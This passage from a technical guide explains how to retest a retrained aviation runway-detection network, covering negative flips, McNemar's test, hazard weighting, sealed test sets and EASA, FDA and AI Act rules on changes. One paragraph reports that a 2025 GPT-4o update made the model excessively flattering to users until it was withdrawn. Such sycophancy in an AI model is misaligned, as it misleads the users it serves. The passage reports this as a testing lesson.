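The team should verify the downloaded model's signature if there is one. Otherwise it can compare the file's hash with a value from a separate source, such as the laboratory's own staff. It should store the bill of materials as a record of what the supplier claimed, and use an ancestry test if someone reports a defect in a model that might be related. These checks take little time compared with the test flights needed to find out how the fine-tuned detector behaves over a perimeter fence or in haze.

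## Retesting from one release to the next

Suppose that after the runway detector's first year in service, the team adds 2,000 photographs of snow-covered runways to the training data and retrains it to produce a candidate for release 2. The team then has to decide which of the old tests to repeat. In ordinary software, impact analysis keeps that list short. For example, when engineers corrected the late altitude warning, they reran the tests for the affected code and kept the old results for everything else.

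### Why old test results do not carry over

The argument for keeping old test results after a change depends on the changed part being separate from the parts already tested. If a changed function shares no data with another function and never calls it, the change cannot affect that other function. A neural network lacks this separation because every photograph passes through nearly the same weights.

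Fitting a straight line to a few points shows the effect on a small scale. The line *y* = *x* passes through three examples at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Adding a fourth example at (3, 6) changes the best-fitting line to *y* = 1.9*x* − 0.6.

| *x* | Correct answer | Old line | New line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 5.1 |

The new example improved the answer at *x* = 3, but the output changed everywhere except near *x* = 0.67, and all three old answers got worse. A deep network is far more flexible than a line and could in principle change only its answers on snow, but ordinary training does nothing to confine the change to those answers. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that adding data to a fine-tuned model's training set and training again makes many previously correct answers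 wrong.

The team could restore some separation by leaving release 1 untouched, training a second network for snow, and adding a switch that chooses between them. The old test results would still apply whenever the switch chose release 1. But the aircraft would need more computing power, and the switch would need its own tests, since it might send an image of a dry concrete runway in bright sun to the snow network.

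### Comparing two releases image by image

Suppose the team has enlarged its test set to 10,000 photographs. Release 1 marks the runway correctly in 9,500 of them and release 2 in 9,560, so accuracy has risen from 95.0% to 95.6%. These totals don't show how many individual answers changed.

| | Release 2 right | Release 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1 right | 9,380 | 120 | 9,500 |
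| Release 1 wrong | 180 | 320 | 500 |
| Total | 9,560 | 440 | 10,000 |

The 120 photographs that release 1 got right and release 2 gets wrong are negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2020), which defined the term, divides the number of flips by the size of the test set, which gives a negative flip rate of 1.2% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 1.26%. The two rates differ more when the old model is often wrong, so a test report should state which one it uses.

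Churn is a broader measure, the share of all inputs on which the two releases give different answers. Here it is at least 3%, because 300 photographs changed between right and wrong. It would be higher if both releases got some photographs wrong in different ways.

*Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes two further measures. One is the share of previously correct answers that stay correct (9,380 of 9,500, or 98.7%). The other is the share of the new release's errors that are old ones (320 of 440, or 73%). The second matters to pilots who have learned when to distrust the display, because the other 27% of errors would be unfamiliar to them.

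To judge whether release 2 is really better or just lucky on these photographs, the team can use McNemar's test, which considers only the 300 photographs that changed. If the releases were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is:

(180 − 120)² / (180 + 120) = 3,600 / 300 = 12

Two equally good releases would produce a statistic above 3.84 in about one comparison in 20, and 12 or more in about one in 1,900. Release 2 is therefore very probably better on average for photographs like those in the test set. With 480 fixes and 420 negative flips, accuracy would have risen by the same 0.6 points, but the statistic would have been only 4.

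The calculation assumes that the photographs are independent. If the 180 fixes came from only six snowy approaches, the evidence would be much weaker than the statistic implies, and the team should count approaches instead of photographs.

### Weighing each flip by its hazard

McNemar's test counts all failures equally. A blank display is a nuisance to the crew, but an outline drawn on a parallel taxiway could lead them towards the wrong surface. To account for this, the team could take the cases whose result changed between releases, group them by type of failure, and weight each type by its danger.

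| Failure | Weight | Fixed | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outline on the display | 1 | 150 | 60 |
| Outline slightly outside the permitted error | 5 | 28 | 48 |
| Outline on a taxiway | 200 | 2 | 12 |
| Weighted total | | 690 | 2,700 |

By this measure release 2 is clearly worse, even though it makes 60 fewer errors. The result depends on the error weights, so the team should take them from its safety assessment and set them before it sees any results. The taxiway failures are worrying even without weights. If both releases were equally prone to that error, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

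An engineer can inspect 12 photographs in an afternoon and may find that some have wrong labels. Many of the 48 slight errors may be corners whose distance from the correct position grew from 2.9 to 3.1 pixels, an unimportant change that happens to cross the three-pixel limit. A sensible release rule could allow a small number of minor flips but require someone to explain every hazardous one.

Some flips may also appear only when the input is altered. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which an input altered by an attacker fools the new model, though it did not fool the old one. Release 2 might still mark a photograph correctly but fail once the brightness drops by 10%. The team should therefore also repeat its robustness tests and compare those results image by image.

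### How much a clean retest can show

Suppose the team corrects some labels near taxiways and retrains, and the resulting release 3 never marks a taxiway in 3,000 independent approaches. The team can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, by the earlier formula for trials without a failure, *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

An error rate below that limit can still be serious. A test of 3,000 approaches would miss an error that occurs once in 5,000 approaches about 55% of the time. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each making four approaches a day, would then encounter the error roughly every 12 days. A single failure in the 3,000 approaches would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%. The limit is also higher for individual conditions. If the 3,000 approaches are divided equally among 20 combinations of weather and light, each combination has 150 approaches and a limit of 2%.

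Each retrained release has to earn this evidence again. Suppose release 1 completed 100,000 approaches in service without marking a taxiway, which limits its failure rate to about 0.003%. Release 2 can borrow from that record only as far as the two releases agree:

failure rate of release 2 ≤ failure rate of release 1 + rate at which the two disagree

If the team compared the releases on 3,000 new approaches and found no important disagreement, the second term could still be as high as 0.1%. Release 1's excellent service record would hardly affect the total.

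Comparing the two releases still reduces labelling, because a negative flip can occur only where they disagree. The team can run both on all its recorded frames and have annotators look only at frames where the predicted corners differ by more than a few pixels. It should report frames from approaches used in training separately, since both releases have learned from those frames and will probably agree on them more often than on new ones.

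### How a test set wears out

A test score is a fair estimate only if the test photographs had no influence on the model. Even when nobody trains on the photographs, they influence the model each time the team uses a score to make a decision about it.

Suppose the team trains 20 candidates that are all truly 95% accurate, and releases the one with the best score on the 10,000 test photographs. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. If the candidates' errors were unrelated, the best score would be about 0.4 points too high on average, which is two thirds of the improvement in the worked comparison. If the team instead chose the candidate with the best score on a group of 200 snow photographs, that score would be nearly three points too high on average. Real candidates share many errors, so the inflation would usually be smaller.

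Engineers can bias the test results further by studying the failures. If the detector fails on 30 test photographs of one airport and engineers collect similar training photographs, its next score on those 30 will improve more than its performance elsewhere.

Evidence from public benchmarks suggests that reusing a test set often distorts results less than theory allows. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection methods as closely as possible. Existing models were 3 to 15 percentage points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new ImageNet ones. But models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. The researchers attributed the drops mainly to slightly harder images rather than years of reuse. A small test set for one rare condition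 deserves less confidence, because a few photographs can determine a model's score.

The simplest remedy is to keep two test sets. Engineers can use an open regression set as often as they like, study its failures, and add every fault reported from service. Its score does not estimate performance in service, because they choose many of its photographs after an earlier release failed on them. The team needs a sealed set for that estimate. Someone outside the development group should hold it, run only the final candidate on it, and at first report only a pass or a fail. The record for each release should include the number of times anyone has used the sealed set.

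New approaches can then replace part of the sealed set at each release, and the retired photographs can move to the open set. If the team must reuse the same sealed set for ten releases, it can divide the permitted risk of a false pass among them, so that an overall risk of 5% becomes 0.5% per release. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another method, in which a program adds noise to its answers and reveals information about the sealed data only when the sealed score differs noticeably from the training score. This lets the team reuse the same data many more times, although a small safety team may find a strict limit on access easier to explain to a regulator.

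### Training methods that preserve correct answers

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. The method in *Positive-Congruent Training* adds a term to the loss that pulls the new model's outputs towards the old model's, with more weight on examples the old model got right:

loss = ordinary loss + Σ weight × distance(new output, old output)

A later method, ELODI, trains one model to imitate the average output of several, which gives some of the stability of averaging without running them all in service.

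*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods when an update adds new classes of object. New classes tend to reduce the margin by which the correct class outscores the others, so small shifts can overturn old answers. The paper's method adds a constant to the new classes' scores during training and removes it afterwards. The constant makes the new classes artificially easy to predict, so the network has to learn wider margins for the old ones. To protect accuracy on the new classes, the network is also trained to imitate both the old release and an ordinary model trained on all the classes.

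| Method, 18-layer network | Negative flips, CIFAR-100 | Negative flips, ImageNet | Overall error, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 14.04% | 9.15% | 32.88% |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 11.94% | 8.09% | 32.69% |
| ELODI | 10.56% | 7.61% | 32.13% |
| Ricci and colleagues, version 1 | 9.26% | 6.09% | 32.76% |
| Ricci and colleagues, version 2 | 9.26% | 6.02% | 34.12% |

The best methods removed about a third of the negative flips. Version 2 of the new method had slightly fewer flips on ImageNet than version 1, but its overall error was more than a percentage point higher than with ordinary retraining. None of the methods brought the number of flips close to zero, so engineers have fewer flips to examine but still have to retest. The runway team would also have to adapt the methods, because its update adds a weather condition instead of a class, and its detector outputs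 positions.

Weight interpolation is simpler. The developer retrains as usual and then averages the old and new weights:

released weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × retrained weights

With α = 0.3, for example, the release stays closer to the old behaviour but may lose some of the improvement on snow. The result is a third model that nobody has tested, so every test has to run on the averaged weights.

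*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that required the flip rate to stay at zero or below a fixed value, though in practice the researchers relaxed this into a penalty during training. The paper's own method deals with a narrower update, in which a model that answers questions about images gains the ability to decline. The method uses held-out images to measure how many correct answers the change would lose, and sets the threshold for declining accordingly. The runway team could treat a new rule for blanking the display in the same way, since such a rule can remove correct outlines along with wrong ones.

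Another approach is to keep both models in service and choose between their answers. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that could identify negative flips in language models without knowing the correct answer, so that a system could send risky cases back to the old model. In five updates within the same model family, the old models solved between 43 and 125 of the problems in one programming test, and each new model failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while measures of how far the two models' probabilities differed helped more often with harder mathematics and programming. Combining several such measures rarely helped.

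The fallback system is only a proof of concept. An aircraft using it would have to run two detectors and a selection rule, and the developer would have to approve and maintain the combination as one product.

Any method that imitates an old release or averages it into the new one makes the new release depend on the old one, as a warm start does, so the training record has to include the old release's hash.

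### A driving update that caused false braking

A Tesla software update in October 2021 caused a regression in vehicles on public roads. On 23 October the company sent version 10.3 of its "Full Self-Driving" beta to owners in a test programme. Some drivers soon reported false collision warnings, and some cars braked automatically when nothing was in the way. Tesla went back to the previous version the next day and then issued a corrected one. Its recall report to the US road safety regulator (21V-846) covers 11,704 vehicles, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

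According to the report, the update introduced a communication fault between two chips in the driving computer. The fault could appear after the car woke from a low-power state. The neural networks that processed video on one of the chips then ran less consistently than they should have, so the software miscalculated other vehicles' speeds and reacted to dangers that did not exist.

Replaying stored images through the networks in a laboratory would probably not have revealed this fault, because it arose from the timing of the complete system. A regression test for the runway detector should therefore also run on the real computer with live video, starting from each of the computer's power states. The case also shows the value of keeping the old release ready to install. Tesla could replace software over the air within a day. An aircraft operator would need an approved procedure and might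 have to visit every aircraft, so it would have to rely more on finding the fault beforehand or on switching the display off.

### What EASA reopens after a change

EASA's 2024 concept paper covers four kinds of change to an approved model. For each, EASA lists the objectives that apply again and those for which the developer can reuse evidence from the previous project.

| Change | EASA's example | Data | Training | Implementation |
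|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | A function approved for one airport moves to another | Most objectives apply | LM-04 to LM-15 | IMP-02 to IMP-11 |
| Application | A model that detects aircraft now has to detect drones | Most objectives apply | LM-01 to LM-15 | IMP-01 to IMP-11 |
| Development environment | A newer version of the training framework | Only DM-08 | LM-01 to LM-15 | IMP-01 to IMP-11 |
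| Inference platform | A new processor or software architecture in service | Only DM-08 | None | IMP-01 to IMP-11 |

Objectives DM-08, LM-16 and IMP-12 also apply after every change. They require confirmation that the checks on the data, the trained model and the deployed component are complete.

When the development environment changes, EASA reopens all 15 training objectives, from the description of the model's architecture to tests of stability and robustness. This is the row of the table most likely to surprise a software engineer, who might expect a newer version of a tool to need only a short check. Reopening the objectives is reasonable if the developer retrains, since the new framework will probably produce a different model.

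The team can avoid this work by keeping the old framework for as long as it still runs. When the team has to upgrade, it should first retrain on the old data with the new framework and count the flips before adding the snow photographs. If it changed the framework and the data together, it could not tell which change had broken a given approach.

Moving the detector to a new processor reopens no training objectives, because the trained weights stay the same. Using it at a new airport reopens more objectives than one might expect, including some about the training process. If the team doesn't retrain the detector for the new airport, it could reasonably argue that the original training records still satisfy the training objectives, and concentrate on tests with photographs of that airport.

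None of the four rows covers the most common update, which is to correct labels or add photographs and then retrain for the same function, conditions, framework and processor. The closest match is probably the list for a development environment plus the data objectives for whatever is new. If the new photographs show snow-covered runways and the approved operational design domain excluded them, the team is also widening the domain and would have to agree with EASA which row applies.

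### Change plans that the FDA approves in advance

Under the usual US rules, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device has to apply to the FDA again. A manufacturer that wants to retrain a model every year could therefore have to apply every year. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review a series of changes in advance.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, evaluate performance and deliver updates. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of those changes. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application.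 The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans, and expects hospitals to buy new scanner models. Its plan could allow one retraining a year with scans from the new scanners. The protocol might require the new release to find at least 93% of bleeds on those scanners. That requirement alone would let the company release a version that performs worse than the previous one on the scanners hospitals already own.

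Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary, lists several safeguards against this. The manufacturer checks that performance has not declined in areas the change was not meant to affect, sets criteria for going back to the previous version, and considers the effects of the changes individually and together. In the example, the protocol could forbid a drop of more than one point on any existing scanner. Because a stable average can hide negative flips, the company could also limit those, for example by allowing none among large bleeds.

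If a retrained version fails these tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The plan also has versions, and the guidance has a section on controlling them. The manufacturer should therefore store each release with the version of the plan that authorised it and the test results that the plan required.

EASA's four categories determine how much evidence a developer must produce again after a change. An FDA plan sets the tests and pass marks before the manufacturer trains the new model, which makes it harder to choose a favourable test afterwards. The runway team could do the same on its own initiative by showing its regulator the hazard weights and flip limits before retraining.

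### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system already on the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. If a customer or other third party makes the change, that party takes over the provider's duties.

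CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies this definition to invented cases. In one, a company retrains a system for ranking job applicants on the latest 12 months of applications. The new data is of the same kind, but the system's relative accuracy across demographic groups shifts slightly. This change may be substantial, depending on how large the shift is and whether the original assessment covered such retraining. The European Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026, so providers had no official examples to follow.

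Planning ahead helps here, as it does in the United States. For systems that continue to learn in service, the Act expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Planning may also help with frozen models that developers retrain offline, because the general definition covers only changes the provider did not foresee or plan. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the original assessment.

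Authorities would have little reason to trust the result of a plan that allowed "retraining on new data" without limits. The brain-scan company would have a better case if its documentation named the scanner types, the minimum performance for each and the maximum number of negative flips allowed.

The EU's general guide to product rules adds that, after a substantial modification, the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. This works for a machine that gets a new guard rail but keeps the same motor. After retraining a network, the manufacturer can rarely tell that an aspect is unaffected without repeating the tests. It could justify keeping earlier results for a separate alarm or display, but probably not for any output of the network.

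A second invented case concerns a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and three others use its results directly or indirectly. The supplier retrains the first system on a larger group of patients, within its approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But its scores now mean something slightly different. Another system uses those scores to decide how closely to watch patients after surgery, and its alarms may become less reliable although nobody has changed it. The risk to patients may therefore increase without a substantial modification to any of the systems. The runway team could cause a similar problem if a new release produced higher confidence values and the monitor still used the old threshold. The team has to retest the components that receive the detector's output as well as the detector itself.

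Once the postponed rules take effect, these provisions will matter more to medical device makers than to aircraft suppliers, whom they do not bind directly.

### A new version of the supplier's weights

If the laboratory that trained the downloaded image model publishes a better version and the runway team adopts it, the team's photographs, labels and code stay the same, and only one hash in its training record changes. That hash identifies the downloaded weights, which set the starting value of almost every weight in the detector, so the team should expect more differences from the previous release than after adding 2,000 photographs.

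*MUSCLE* (2024) measured negative flips in language models adapted to particular tasks when their base model changed. Flips occurred in many combinations of models and tasks, and in some the rate exceeded 60%. Part of this comes from tasks such as summarising, where researchers score quality on a continuous scale and a tiny drop can count as a flip. Updates that improved average performance only a little tended to cause more flips, so a small improvement in the supplier's benchmark score is a poor reason to switch.

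The paper's remedy is to add a small set of weights, trained to keep the adapted model compatible with its predecessor. This reduced the flip rate from 10.3% to 6.1% in one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. In an update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 on another task, the rate rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%.

Averaging old and new weights is unlikely to help here. It works best when both releases started from the same pretrained weights. If the laboratory trained its new version from a different random start, the units of the two networks do not correspond, and an averaged unit may not perform the function of either original unit.

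*RAGFlip* (2026) studies a similar replacement in search systems that supply documents to a language model. A developer replaces the component that finds the documents with one that someone else trained independently, without retraining either. The paper measures the effect on each query because earlier search research had found that average results can improve while the results for individual queries get worse.

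Customers of hosted models may face such a replacement without choosing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users found that it had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company later wrote that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured flattery. A customer that relied on the supplier's test results would also have missed the change.

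EASA's four kinds of change don't include new base weights from a supplier. Given EASA's rules for transfer learning, the safest reading is that the detector becomes a new model that shares only its data with the old one. CERRE discusses a case under the AI Act in which a supplier replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system, which significantly affects accuracy. Whether that is a substantial modification again depends on what the original assessment anticipated.

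Because the team has archived its old copy, it can decline the new version unless there is a defect to correct. If it considers switching, it should fine-tune several detectors from each version with different seeds and compare the two groups, as it would when judging a label correction. It also has to repeat the tests for inherited associations, such as the one with chain-link fences. The old results are no evidence about the new weights, which the laboratory may have trained on different photographs.
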